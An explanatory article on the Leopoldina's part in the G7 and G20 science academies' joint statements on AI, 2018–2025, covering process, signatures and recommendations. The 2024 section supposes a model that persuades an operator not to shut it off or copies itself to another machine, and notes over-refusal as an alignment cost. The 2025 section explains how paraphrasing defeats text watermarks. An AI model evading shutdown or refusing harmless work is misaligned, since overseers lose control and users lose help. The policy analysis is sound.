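# The Leopoldina and the joint statements of science academies on artificial intelligence for the G7 and G20

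## How science academies advise the G7 and G20, and the Leopoldina's role

The science academies' joint statements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts of a few pages that national academies write together and give to governments before a G7 or G20 summit. The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina is one of their signatories. The academies of the G7 countries have published four statements that address AI: *Realizing our digital future* (2018), *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019), a separate statement with the same title (2024), and *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025). The G20 academies included AI in a broader statement in 2024. All of these statements are non-binding recommendations.

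The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G20 adds twelve countries, among them China, India and Brazil, as well as the European Union and the African Union. The presidency of each group rotates each year, and the country that holds it hosts the leaders' summit. The science academies follow the same rotation. Their yearly process is called Science7 (S7) for the G7 and Science20 (S20) for the G20.

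### How a statement comes about

The academy of the host country leads each round of statements. According to the Leopoldina's *G7 Policy Advice*, the statements address topics on the summit's agenda. Before the 2025 summit in Canada, the Leopoldina (2025) explained that the topics should also require a multilateral approach. The host academy seems to have the first say on topics, and it starts early. The Royal Society of Canada, host in 2025, held public discussions on its themes from October 2024, including one on advanced technologies and data in January 2025. When the academies met in Ottawa in May 2025 to present the finished texts, France's preparations for 2026 were already on their agenda.

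Drafting takes months and involves many people. In *Advancing Science for Society* (2025), the Royal Society of Canada's programme booklet for the Ottawa meeting, the academy's president, Alain-G. Gagnon, thanked a scientific oversight committee for that year's S7, teams of authors, teams of peer reviewers, and experts chosen by each of the seven academies, but did not say who wrote what.

Each academy then has to approve the result. In the most recent round, according to the Royal Society of Canada's *G7 science academies present joint statements ahead 2026 leaders' summit in Paris* (2026), expert groups from the academies prepared the statements, and each academy reviewed and approved them before final adoption. The heads of the academies sign the statements. The US National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* describes them as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".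 The Leopoldina similarly says of its advice in general that its experts set out options and elected politicians decide.

The academies give their statements to the host government first. In 2025 they did so on the last morning of the Ottawa meeting, in a fifteen-minute slot that included the group photograph. They then sent the statements to all the G7 governments, according to the Académie des sciences' *Sommet des académies du G7* (2025). In 2026 they presented their texts to President Emmanuel Macron in person, and the texts went to the other capitals through the sherpas, the officials who prepare a summit for each leader.

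Governments receive the finished statements shortly before they meet. The academies published their 2024 statements about two months before the summit. They handed over the 2025 statements a little over five weeks ahead, and those of 2022 and 2026 just under four weeks ahead. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of about 150 academies, notes in *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) that academies and governments also confer while the statements are being prepared, and that some points come up only in private.

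### Declining to sign

An academy may decline to sign a joint statement. The Royal Society's *G-Science Academies meetings* describes this as exceptional, but the Leopoldina did so in 2025. All seven academies signed that year's statements on advanced technologies and on climate and health. Only the Canadian, French, Italian and Japanese academies signed the third, *Sustainable Migration*. A note beneath their signatures records that the Leopoldina, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society "abstained from endorsing this document", but gives no reason. The Royal Society's announcement, *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025), simply mentions that the Society signed two statements.

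In 2025 the Leopoldina endorsed the text on AI and data but declined to sign another text in the same round. Its signature therefore seems to reflect a decision about the content rather than automatic approval of whatever the host proposed.

### From 2005 to the present form

The academies have met in this way since 2005. Their first two statements dealt with climate change and science and technology for African development. The group of governments was then the G8, which included Russia, and the academies often invited other countries. In 2007, when Germany held the presidency, the academies of the "G8+5" (the eight members and five large emerging economies) met for two days in Halle, the Leopoldina's home city, with the chair of the network of African academies, and drafted recommendations on energy efficiency and climate protection. According to the Leopoldina (2007), its then president,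 Volker ter Meulen, had invited them. The Leopoldina was not yet Germany's national academy.

Russia was due to preside in 2014, but the other members suspended it from the group, and the academies issued no statements that year. The Royal Society of Canada nonetheless counts 2026 as the 22nd consecutive year of joint statements, which is the number of years since 2005 if 2014 is included. Since 2015, the academies of the seven G7 countries have formed the core of the process, occasionally joined by a guest.

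The younger group, S20, brings together the G20 academies, which first met in Halle on 22 March 2017, during Germany's G20 presidency. They handed Chancellor Angela Merkel a four-page statement, *Improving Global Health* (2017), prepared under the Leopoldina's lead. Merkel (2017), in *Speech by Federal Chancellor Angela Merkel*, called the meeting "a world premiere" and said that good experience with the G7 and G8 had persuaded the government to widen the circle at G20 level too. The wider circle she had in mind also included business, trade unions, non-governmental organisations, think tanks, women and young people, each with its own group in the summit process that year.

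It is not entirely clear who had the idea for S20. In its *G20 Policy Advice*, the Leopoldina writes that it initiated S20 in coordination with the German government, and a few lines later that the government launched the process. Elsewhere it credits Merkel's initiative for its advisory work with the G7 and G20 academies. Most likely the chancellery wanted such a body and the Leopoldina organised it.

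S20 is a forum whose secretariat moves each year with the G20 presidency, according to S20 South Africa's *About Science20 (S20)*. After Germany, it went to Argentina, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Italy, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the US National Academy of Sciences is the host for 2026. The Brazilian round of 2024 met in March and July and produced *Science for Global Transformation*. AI was one of its five areas, along with subjects such as the bioeconomy and the energy transition, according to S20 South Africa's *All S20 Editions*.

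### The Leopoldina's mandate and the years it led

Four physicians founded the Leopoldina in 1652 as a society for exchange in medicine and the natural sciences. It became Germany's national academy in 2008 and now has around 1,700 members from more than 30 countries. In that role it also represents German science in dealings with academies abroad, including in S7 and S20.

Leading a round is a separate job, which comes with the German presidency. For the 2022 summit at Schloss Elmau the German government officially mandated the Leopoldina to run the S7 process, as the academy announced in *Science academies present statements for G7 summit*. It had last had that role in 2015. With the first S20 round of 2017, this makes three years in which the Leopoldina led as national academy:

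| Year | Process | Topics of the statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | S7 | Antibiotic resistance and infectious diseases; neglected tropical diseases; the future of the ocean |
| 2017 | S20 | Global health |
| 2022 | S7 | Antiviral drugs; One Health (human, animal and environmental health as one problem); the ocean and the polar ice; decarbonisation |

None of these eight statements is about AI. Five concern health and disease, and three concern the oceans and the climate. The Leopoldina has taken part in writing AI statements, but other academies have always led the work: the Royal Society of Canada in 2018 and 2025, the French Académie des sciences in 2019, the Italian Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei in 2024 and, for the G20, the Brazilian Academy of Sciences in 2024. The G7 presidency returns to each country every seven years, so if the rotation holds, the Leopoldina will not lead S7 again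 before 2029.

### What can be known about one academy's share

The public record only partly shows which ideas in the academies' joint statements on AI came from the Leopoldina.

The Leopoldina's signature on a joint statement is the firmest evidence of its role. It shows that the academy approved the whole text, including any sentence its own experts might have phrased differently, but not that it proposed any particular recommendation.

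Names of experts would be more informative, and academies do sometimes publish them. In 2026 the Royal Society of Canada named a Canadian topic lead for each of the three statements, such as the physicist Peter G. Brown of Western University for the one on satellite constellations. The Leopoldina's press release on the 2024 statements, *From sustainable agriculture to AI*, names no German drafters. It summarises the AI text as the common position of the S7 academies and describes that year's six statements as produced under the direction of the Lincei "with the involvement of" the Leopoldina. That wording would fit a German expert who wrote several paragraphs or one who sent in a few comments. The release also quotes Gerald Haug, the Leopoldina's president at the time, but the remarks cover all six topics together and mention AI only at the end of a list.

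Press releases also need to be read with some care. In 2025 the Leopoldina wrote that its new president, Bettina Rockenbach, "was responsible for the topic of advanced technologies and data security" at the Ottawa meeting. A reader could easily take this to mean that she had led the drafting. The meeting's programme lists her as one of two panellists, with Junko Hibiya of the Science Council of Japan, in an hour-long session moderated by the Canadian computer scientist Raouf Boutaba. The panellists were to discuss developments in their own academies and countries. Rockenbach may have done more beforehand, but the programme documents only the panel. The same press release lists migration among the round's core topics but does not mention that the Leopoldina had abstained from the migration statement.

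German translations are even weaker evidence, because they don't show who wrote the original. The Leopoldina offers a German version of the 2019 AI statement, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Gesellschaft* (2019), which names no authors and says at the top that it is a translation from English and not an official G7 document. The academy's international department used machine translation tools to help make a working translation of at least one of the 2024 statements, *Wissenschaft und Vermittlung von Kulturerbe* (2024), on cultural heritage, and gave it a similar label. These versions help German readers and officials, but the English text is the one to use for exact wording.

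Anything the Leopoldina told the German government privately about AI would not appear in these documents. It is safest to read a recommendation in an AI statement as a position that the signing academies shared and that the Leopoldina was willing to put its name to.

### The Chief Science Advisers' Roundtable

The Leopoldina's president also takes part in the G20 Chief Science Advisers' Roundtable, a separate body that outsiders can easily confuse with S20. The Roundtable brings together the people who advise the G20 governments on science. India set it up during its G20 presidency in 2023, and South Africa resumed it in 2025.

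S20 is a process among academies, and the Leopoldina takes part in it and endorses its statements as an institution. At the Roundtable, Rockenbach represents Germany *ad personam*, meaning as an individual, on behalf of the federal government. The Leopoldina describes the two processes as independent of each other. Rockenbach is both the Leopoldina's president and Germany's representative at the Roundtable. In Canada, different people hold these roles. Mona Nemer is the government's Chief Science Advisor, while the Royal Society of Canada has its own president and speaks for itself in S7 and S20.

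The two bodies also publish separately. For the Johannesburg summit of November 2025, South Africa's National Advisory Council on Innovation led the work on the G20 Chief Science Advisers' Roundtable (2025) outcome statement. The five-page statement discusses what research, technology and innovation contribute to economic growth, social progress and sustainable development. The S20 academies, including the Leopoldina, sent a statement on climate change and well-being to the same summit.

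## The statements of 2018 and 2019

### The digital statement of 2018

AI entered the academies' advice in 2018 as part of the wider subject of digital technology. The Royal Society of Canada led that year's round. According to its *Science, Trust, and Democracy in the Digital Age* (2019), Catherine Middleton chaired the working group that prepared the draft. The academies finalised the text in March and published it on 17 May, together with a statement on the Arctic. Between those dates, the Canadian academy held a half-day meeting on the digital theme in Ottawa. The trade publication Research Money reported in *G7 Science Summit examines repercussions stemming from tsunami of new digital technologies* that both keynote speakers came from AI organisations.

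The G7 science academies' six-page statement *Realizing Our Digital Future and Shaping Its Impact on Knowledge, Industry* (2018) lists AI and machine learning alongside crowdsourcing, blockchain and big data analytics. The academies describe five policy challenges (access, information quality, transparency, work and ethics) and propose six principles for action to address them.

Their most specific remarks on AI concern "black boxed" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Companies and authorities were using such algorithms to score people's risk, shortlist job candidates, set online prices and choose what users see on social media. The academies conceded that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can be too complex to explain easily, and suggested that oversight might have to rest on how these systems work in practice. But they set a stricter principle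 for developers, that machine learning methods should be "interpretable by non-specialists". It is hard to see how a developer could satisfy this for a system whose outputs even specialists struggle to explain.

The academies wanted employees to share in the gains through shorter or more flexible hours, higher wages and better conditions, and they wanted tax policy to direct part of the benefit to society. They also called for democratic oversight of internet providers and social media companies, and for governments to prevent monopolies in the digital economy. Weaponised AI appears only in a parenthesis, as an example of something people can build before they have clear ethical guidelines for it.

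The Leopoldina publicly added little of its own. Its press release, *Academies adress G7 countries with statements* (2018), repeats the joint announcement almost word for word and does not mention AI. In *Release of the statements of the G7 science academies* (2018), the Royal Society of Canada quoted only one president of another academy, Sébastien Candel of France, who spoke of ethical concerns about big data.

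### The eight recommendations of 2019

A year later the academies gave AI its own statement. The Leopoldina (2019) opened its February newsletter by predicting that 2019 would be "the year of artificial intelligence". On 19 March it co-hosted a conference on AI in Berlin, with machine learning researchers such as Klaus-Robert Müller and Bernhard Schölkopf among the announced speakers. On 24 March the G7 academies met in Paris, hosted by the French Académie des sciences. According to the Leopoldina's *G7 agenda* (2019), the host had proposed three themes: trust in science, AI, and citizen science (research by people who are not professional scientists). The Leopoldina (2019) told its members in its April newsletter that the academies had written their statements at this meeting. The editorial in that issue discussed only the statement on trust.

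*Artificial intelligence and society* bears the date 6 May 2019 and runs to five pages. Seven academies signed it:

- the Royal Society of Canada
- the Académie des sciences (France)
- the Leopoldina (Germany)
- the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei (Italy)
- the Science Council of Japan
- the Royal Society (United Kingdom)
- the National Academy of Sciences (United States)

The text refers back to the 2018 "declaration of Ottawa", where the academies had already dealt with education and equal access.

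The G7 science academies addressed their recommendations to two groups at once: policy makers "should encourage" them and scientists "should commit to" them. In short form, they are:

1. Share the benefits of AI across society and pay close attention to its effect on employment.
2. Make AI systems and data trustworthy, through data that are of good quality, unbiased and traceable, and keep personal data from unauthorised parties.
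3. Make AI systems and data safe and secure, above all in applications that involve human vulnerability, which "may require provably correct systems".
4. Do more research on explainable AI. Give people enough information about important decisions that an AI system suggests, and let them challenge those decisions, for instance by refusing a treatment or lodging an appeal.
5. Draw on many disciplines, from engineering and medicine to economics, ethics and the humanities.
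6. Prepare citizens for AI through education, information and dialogue.
7. Promote public debate on the destructive and military use of AI, and have the relevant United Nations body consider international undertakings that limit the risks of autonomous weapons.
8. Encourage exchanges of talent and cooperation between public research and companies, partly to collect the large amounts of data that AI needs.

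Most of these recommendations give general directions rather than specific measures. They have no budgets or deadlines, and the unnamed UN body is the only institution given a task. They include no call to slow down, and the eighth is even aimed at "safe and rapid deployment" where AI could greatly benefit people.

### Jobs and data

The academies did not predict how many jobs AI would destroy. They wrote that studies attempting this involve great uncertainty about the speed of change and the share of tasks that machines could take over. Researchers can more easily examine which existing jobs are vulnerable than foresee new ones. The academies expected technology to make populations richer in the long run, but with a transition in which some people and places lose out and inequality may grow. The outcome would depend on politics, economics and culture as well as on the technology.

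In 2019 the academies proposed milder remedies than in 2018: more research, the teaching of key concepts in schools, and new apprenticeships in AI skills. They dropped their demands on wages, working hours and tax, and wrote more generally of policies that spread the benefits.

Because much of AI requires huge volumes of data, the academies suggested new frameworks to make data available, including private data of public interest. They also wanted regulations on the access of banks, insurers and potential employers to confidential data, which is in tension with the aim of wider availability. Part of their answer was to document what each dataset means, where it comes from and how people have processed it. This documentation helps with quality and traceability, but it doesn't determine who may have access to the data.

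### Explanations and monitoring

Deep learning was among the most successful methods in 2019 and also among the hardest to explain. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a program that finds more tumours and one whose workings a doctor can follow. The academies asked for this trade-off to be made explicit, for a description of each algorithm's limits, and for further work on explainable models. They thought that in medicine a diagnosis without an explanation "is unlikely to be acceptable".

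In 2019, the academies dropped their 2018 demand that non-specialists be able to interpret every machine learning method. They replaced it with a research goal and a right to challenge decisions. This seems more workable, because a patient can refuse a treatment without understanding the model behind it. Much depends on what counts as "sufficient information", which the academies left undefined.

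At least one prominent German researcher, the Leopoldina member Müller, held a similar view. In October 2019 Müller debated AI with the philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí in Hanover. The Leopoldina's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) announced the event with the question of whether AI is "controlled intelligence". According to the Leopoldina (2019), both thought AI could be used safely only if people can trace the criteria by which a system has learned to decide. Otherwise nobody would notice when it relied on a wrong criterion, or when unbalanced training data led it to discriminate. The report of the event does not mention the G7 statement, and German comment on the statement is hard to find.

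The academies also hoped that explanations would help to prevent bias. They used the legal term "disparate impact" for unintended discrimination by an algorithm, and described it as a personal attribute, such as ethnicity or age, directly affecting a decision. Lawyers normally use the term for indirect effects, as when a lender's program has no data on applicants' ethnicity but refuses one group far more often because it relies on postcodes.

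Systems that keep learning after their release pose a further problem. The academies called them "on-line evolving systems" and warned that they can drift from their initial state, for example in how they treat gender and race. A hiring program could pass every check for bias on its first day and then learn from the choices of managers who prefer men. The first-day checks would then be little evidence that the program is still unbiased. The academies therefore asked for monitoring of what such systems produce.

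In the G7 science academies' text, "on-line" describes learning during use, whether or not the system has a network connection. German readers may miss this because the Leopoldina's translation refers to systems that evolve "im Internet" (on the internet). A diagnostic program that learns inside a closed hospital network would fall outside the German wording, although the warning applies to such a system.

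Medicine was the academies' main example of AI in use. They saw AI as support for clinicians. It could work through large numbers of research papers, find weak correlations in large datasets and analyse images, while doctors would still make the diagnosis and choose the therapy. They wanted designers to consider from the start how users would work with a system, how to verify it, and whether it worked well for different groups of patients.

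### What "provably correct" means

The academies did not explain the phrase "provably correct systems". In computer science, a program is provably correct if there is a mathematical proof that it meets a written requirement, the specification, for every possible input. Formal verification means constructing and checking such a proof, usually with the help of software.

A pump that gives a patient a painkiller, for example, must never deliver more than a maximum dose *M*. When a doctor requests a dose *r*, the pump's program delivers *M* if *r* is greater than *M*, and *r* otherwise. The proof that the program respects the limit has two cases. If *r* is greater than *M*, the pump delivers exactly *M*, which is within the limit. Otherwise, it delivers *r*, which is at most *M*. These two cases cover every possible request, so the limit holds even for requests that nobody thought to test.

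Testing provides weaker evidence. If a programmer later added an emergency mode that passes the doctor's request straight through, a thousand tests in normal mode would still succeed. The proof would fail, because it has to cover emergency mode too, where *r* can exceed *M*.

A proof also has limits. If a nurse enters an adult's maximum for a child, the program still meets its specification and the child still gets too much. The proof doesn't help either if the motor delivers more than the program commands.

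With machine learning, writing the specification is often the obstacle. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a tumour, so developers train a program on examples instead. They can still prove narrower properties, or surround a learned component with a simple, verified one. In the pump, a learned program could propose the dose *r*, and the limit would hold however the program arrived at that number. If a system goes on learning, a proof about its current version may not apply to later ones.

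The academies' recommendation is therefore realistic for some parts of a medical device and much harder to meet for others, so the cautious "may require" is appropriate. The German translation is firmer. It refers to applications that could endanger people and that *require* provably correct systems, and it changes several instances of "should" to "must", so a German official reading only the translation would think the academies had asked for more than they did.

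### Robots among people

The academies had qualified their earlier mention of formal verification with "may", but in the passage on robots they wrote that robotics design "requires" it, along with software certification. Their reason was physical safety. Until recently robots had worked mainly in factories, away from people, but now they increasingly moved in the same space, where a mistake by a robot arm can break someone's wrist.

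The Leopoldina may have influenced this passage. In September 2018 it held a symposium on robotics and AI in Paris with the Académie des sciences, its partner under a 2012 agreement that, according to the Leopoldina, also covers work on G7 statements. The two academies then published a one-page position paper. *Towards a Joint German-French Robotics AI Strategy* (2018) argues that robotics is central to AI and that people too often treat the two as separate fields. The symposium and the G7 statement both contrast AI that processes data with machines that act in the physical world. But the Académie shared this interest and, as host, could have introduced the subject on its own.

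### Autonomous weapons

The academies warned that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, might start a new arms race, make wars easier to begin, or be used by oppressors and terrorists.

The academies reported that "some organizations" wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, modelled on the conventions against chemical and biological weapons, but did not call for one themselves. They said a ban would need a precise definition of weapons and of autonomy, without making clear whether they meant this as an objection or as a task for diplomats. Ian Kerr, a law and ethics scholar who spoke at the Ottawa meeting in 2018, had demanded a ban in a letter to Canada's prime minister, written with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Research Money reported more than 200 signatories.

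As long as there is no ban, the academies say, every weapon system should comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. They also say armed forces should fit these weapons into their chains of command so that specific people remain responsible and legally accountable.

Both conditions are demanding. The academies wanted compliance with the law to be "guaranteed", but a few paragraphs earlier they had described AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain and whose behaviour can drift. They did not discuss whether anyone could guarantee compliance for a weapon built on these methods. They also did not ask that a person approve each attack. A commander who took responsibility for a weapon after an attack would seem to satisfy the text, even if the machine had chosen the target.

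### The pace of progress

Near the end of the statement, the academies warned that expectations "often over estimate the pace of technological change", and that fantasy stories influence the popular image of AI more than scientific evidence does. The warning appears in the section on robots, so they may have been thinking mainly of those, and for robots it was justified. The Leopoldina's *Data Science versus Motion Intelligence* (2018), which announced that year's symposium, had pointed out that computers could compete with people at chess and Go, but no machine could open a bottle of wine.

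Some German experts were similarly cautious about AI as a whole. Sami Haddadin, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich who had spoken at the symposium, gave the Leopoldina's Christmas lecture in December 2019. In the Leopoldina's preview of the lecture, he said humans were "far superior" to machines in nearly every respect. He said only humans could think abstractly and draw conclusions in very different contexts, had such physical skills, and could combine the two.

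This caution has proved excessive for software. A single AI model can now write, program and do mathematics, including much of the abstract thinking that Haddadin reserved for people. Physical skills have developed more slowly. When the G7 science academies published their second statement with the same title in 2024, the Leopoldina already catalogued it under "Large Language Models".

The academies did not address that subject in 2019. They listed AI's successes as "specialized tasks", such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, and their recommendations fit such tools. A regulator can ask whether a program that does one job does it safely. But when people use a general-purpose model for thousands of jobs, it is unclear what to test and who is responsible for which use.

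Loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, does not appear either. The passage on drifting systems comes closest, since it covers systems that may change in ways their makers did not want. But the remedy it gives is to monitor the output, which only helps if people can recognise the unwanted behaviour and can still correct it.

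## The statements of 2024 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2023, the academies mentioned AI only in statements on other subjects, such as digital health. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2024 the academies of both the G7 and the G20 returned to AI as a topic of its own.

### The G7 statement of April 2024

The G7 academies, led by Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, published their second statement titled *Artificial intelligence and society* on 12 April 2024. The Lincei had combined that year's S7 with a parallel group for the social sciences and humanities. This is probably why the British Academy, which represents those subjects in the United Kingdom, signed alongside the Royal Society and the other six national academies, bringing the total to eight signatures.

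In 2024 the G7 science academies wrote for policy makers alone, whereas in 2019 they had also addressed scientists. They took the G7 governments' Hiroshima Process of the previous autumn as their starting point. Their twelve points fill three pages and range from cyber security to education. Many mix description with advice, so it is sometimes hard to tell what a government is supposed to do. The points on safety differ most clearly from the 2019 statement.

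### Safety guarantees before deployment

The academies wrote that as AI systems become more capable and "present greater risks to human control", formal safety guarantees "will be required" before anyone deploys them. These guarantees are proofs. The academies had mentioned proofs of this kind in 2019, but said only that applications involving human vulnerability "may require" provably correct systems.

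The condition that triggers the requirement also changed, from the setting in 2019, such as a hospital, to the system's capability in 2024. This moved the requirement from devices, about which engineers can often prove something useful, to general-purpose systems, about which they can prove very little.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can operate an office's computers unaided. It can test the model on ten thousand tasks and count how often it ignores an order to stop. To prove that the model will stay under human control, the company would first need a precise definition of human control, and nobody has one that covers everything such a model might do. The company could prove something narrower, for instance that a separate switch always cuts the model's network access when an operator presses it. That proof would hold whatever the model did, but it would not help if the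 model had persuaded the operator not to press the switch or had already copied itself to another machine.

The academies did not say how capable a system must be before the requirement applies, what the guarantee has to cover or who would check it. It is also unclear whether "will be required" is a forecast or a demand. Taken as a literal demand, it would impose a moratorium on releasing the most capable models until researchers had solved the problem. The eight academies seem unlikely to have meant this, since they gave the requirement only half a sentence. They also asked for strict standards of verification, validation and testing, and for monitoring after deployment, ideally by independent bodies. A regulator would have to rely on these measures if no proof were available.

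The tenth point would be easier to put into practice. Society should draw "the red lines" through regulators and democratic processes, and developers should demonstrate that their systems do not cross them. Drug regulation works similarly, since the manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe enough to sell, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. An AI regulator that had to prove harm would usually have much less access to the model than the company has.

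The academies named no red lines, though. Without a proof, a developer can only show that a model did not misbehave in the situations tested. The academies put this recommendation at the end of a paragraph about exchanging talent between the public and private sectors, where it is easy to miss.

### Open-source models and access to computing

Anyone can download, run and change an open-source AI model, and can remove the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. The academies described a trade-off in which public-sector researchers and small companies benefit from open models while the public bears the risk of misuse. They wanted democratic oversight of decisions to allow or restrict the release of powerful systems, and they wanted the safety rules for proprietary systems to apply also to "all instances" of open-source ones.

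A good argument for equal rules is that a model that helps someone attack a power grid does the same damage whatever its licence. But rules for "instances" are hard to apply equally. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch how people use it and withdraw it, but if ten thousand people have copies on their own machines, nobody can monitor every copy. Equal rules would therefore have to apply mainly before release. Combined with the second point, they could prevent a developer from publishing a sufficiently capable model at all.

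The academies also worried that only rich organisations can afford the computing power for large AI systems. They asked for wider global access to high-performance computing, intergovernmental research hubs, efficient data centres and methods that use less energy. They did not discuss how wider access fits with their caution about open-source models. If more groups can build powerful systems, regulators have more developers to supervise. Publicly run hubs might ease this problem, because governments can set conditions for using their own machines.

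### Human values, AI-generated content and jobs

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act in line with what people want or value. The academies considered this necessary because AI systems "will gain influence". They said it should take cultural diversity into account, but not whose values should prevail where cultures disagree.

They also asked for openness about the economic and social costs of alignment, and for these costs to count in decisions about when and how to use AI. For example, a company might find that training its model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse one harmless request in fifty. If the company publishes that figure, customers and regulators can judge whether the trade-off is acceptable. The provision could also help a developer argue that alignment costs too much.

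The academies wanted governments to promote "legally enforced standards" for AI-generated content, but did not specify whether these should concern labelling, accuracy or liability. They also wanted developers and online platforms to consider provenance systems, which record where a picture or text comes from.

On jobs, the academies suggested incentives for AI that meets unmet needs "rather than simply replacing humans in existing roles". This goes further than the research, teaching and apprenticeships they had proposed in 2019, because the incentives are meant to influence which systems companies build.

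### Less specific advice on weapons

The academies gave stricter advice on safety than before but became vaguer about autonomous weapons. They listed much the same dangers from these weapons as in 2019, but no longer asked for action by the United Nations or for accountable people in the chain of command.

In 2024 the academies reported that some people want a ban and others want strict regulation with human oversight, but did not choose between the two. They called for "quick action by society" and for public discussion. Human oversight is a welcome addition, but they mention it only when describing other people's position. The older text would be more useful to a diplomat preparing for negotiations.

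The reason for the change is unclear. In the same round, the academies published a separate statement on nuclear arms control, so they were not avoiding military subjects in general.

### What the Leopoldina chose to emphasise

Three days after the date of the statement, the Leopoldina presented all six texts of the round to the press. Its paragraph on AI in *From sustainable agriculture to dealing with AI* (2024) begins with data protection and copyright, then calls for telling users how AI systems use their data, how the systems work and what their limits are. It also mentions the traceability of data, education, ethical principles, cooperation between disciplines, and AI that serves the public good.

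All of this is in the statement, but the Leopoldina left out of its release the formal safety guarantees, the risks to human control, the burden of proof on developers, autonomous weapons, and the equal rules for open-source systems. It wrote only that AI has risks "which must be monitored and controlled". A journalist who relied on the release would have concluded that the academies were mainly concerned with privacy and transparency.

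The release covered six statements and had to leave some material out, but it is striking that it omitted the most far-reaching recommendations on AI. The Leopoldina may have thought them too technical for the press or considered data protection more relevant to German readers. It had endorsed the full text, including these recommendations.

### The G20 communiqué and the chair's summary

On 30 July 2024 the Brazilian Academy of Sciences handed the S20 communiqué, *Science for Global Transformation*, to Brazil's G20 presidency. It contains ten recommendations on AI. Eighteen national academies endorsed it, including those of China and Russia, and so did Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of individual scholars. Academia Europaea took part at the European Commission's request and supplied experts for all five topic panels, according to its *Science for Global Transformation* (2024).

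The G7 academies can speak only for a group of close allies. The S20 text has the advantage of including China and Russia, without which few international rules on AI would work. Wider agreement seems to have made its advice on safety less specific.

The Brazilian organisers also published a longer paper on the AI discussions, S20 Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They labelled it a chair's summary and stated at the top that its positions "are not necessarily shared by all S20 members". The chair asked the G20 countries to discuss setting up intergovernmental institutions to regulate AI "that could potentially operate beyond human control or oversight", and called it essential to solve the problem of constraining and aligning systems that may become "more capable than ourselves" in many respects.

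The communiqué's ninth recommendation is weaker than this, because a government can support cooperation in general without giving up any authority, whereas an international regulator could inspect developers or set rules for them. S20 Brasil did not identify the members who disagreed or the passages they objected to, so the Leopoldina's position is unknown. The G7 academies had signed stricter language on safety guarantees three months earlier, but a supporter of safety guarantees may still oppose a new international authority.

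Even the chair's summary is cautious in places, warning against "overregulation and excessive legislation" and describing a global governance framework as something that "might be essential". It does not deal with autonomous weapons. Most of it concerns development: education, databases, computing, the energy and water that AI consumes, and the use of AI for the United Nations' development goals, where the chair found progress insufficient. The chair argued that developing countries cannot depend entirely on AI from abroad, because this could weaken their security and their companies. The S20 summary therefore also treats access to computing as a question of national independence, whereas the G7 academies had treated it as a question of fairness.

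The Leopoldina's own announcement, *Energy production, AI, and bioeconomy* (2024), again focused on less contentious points. It reported that the academies wanted international framework conditions for AI, fair and transparent use, investment in data infrastructure and computing centres, and citizens who understand the technology. Gerald Haug, then the Leopoldina's president, called the academies' recommendation of a price on carbon dioxide "a particular success". He mentioned AI only as an example of a challenge that needs international cooperation.

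### The data security statement of 2025

The Royal Society of Canada led the work on the G7 academies' next statement on AI, *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, a four-page text dated 8 May 2025. The academies defined its subject as systems that collect, process and archive data, including AI systems that use data "to make inferences or perform actions". Because the title does not mention AI, an official looking for advice on the dangers of advanced AI might overlook it.

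The statement relies for its account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in full in January 2025. This was sensible for a short text, because the academies could refer to a detailed review of the evidence instead of writing their own.

Loss of control is one of the risks. The academies had approached this subject gradually, writing about drifting systems in 2019 and "risks to human control" in 2024. In January 2025, Bengio's group thought that existing systems were not yet capable enough to escape control, but its members disagreed widely about how likely this was in the following years.

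The academies also invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that where serious harm is plausible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. A government applying it to AI would require safeguards without waiting for proof that a system can escape control. The usual objection is that precaution can also cause harm, for instance by delaying a system that finds tumours earlier. The academies recognised this and asked for regulation that would "avoid stifling the benefits". The principle does not determine how much delay a given risk justifies, so governments have a great deal of discretion in weighing protection against benefits.

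The academies saw gaps in the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. This is one of the few places where the joint statements deal with a specific law. The Act applies in three G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy, so the Leopoldina was commenting on rules that German companies and authorities have to follow.

### Watermarks, open models and a "CERN for AI"

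In 2024 the academies suggested that developers and platforms consider provenance systems. In 2025 they were sceptical about watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text or picture as AI-generated, because they offer weak protection.

Rephrasing can remove a watermark from AI-generated text. In one watermarking method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves each time the model chooses a word, and the model favours the first half. A human writer who does not know the key uses both halves about equally, so a text of 200 words contains about 100 from the first half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A marked text might contain 140, which is more than five standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to occur by chance. If another program then rephrases the text and the number falls to 108, the excess is only about one standard deviation. That is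 normal for human writing, so the watermark is no longer detectable, even though an AI system wrote every word.

Open-source models add to the problem because users who run them can switch the marking off. The academies repeated their 2024 wording on these models, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had since released a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download. Equal safety rules within the G7 would not have bound DeepSeek in China, and the academies' wording offers little guidance on models from outside the G7.

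The academies also took up the idea of a "CERN for AI". Governments jointly finance CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because no single country wanted to pay for such large machines alone. An AI counterpart would be a more ambitious version of the intergovernmental research hubs of 2024 and could let public researchers build and examine large models without depending on companies. The comparison is weak in one respect, because CERN publishes its results for everyone, while the academies doubted whether powerful AI systems should always be open. The founders of an AI laboratory would have to decide early what it may publish.

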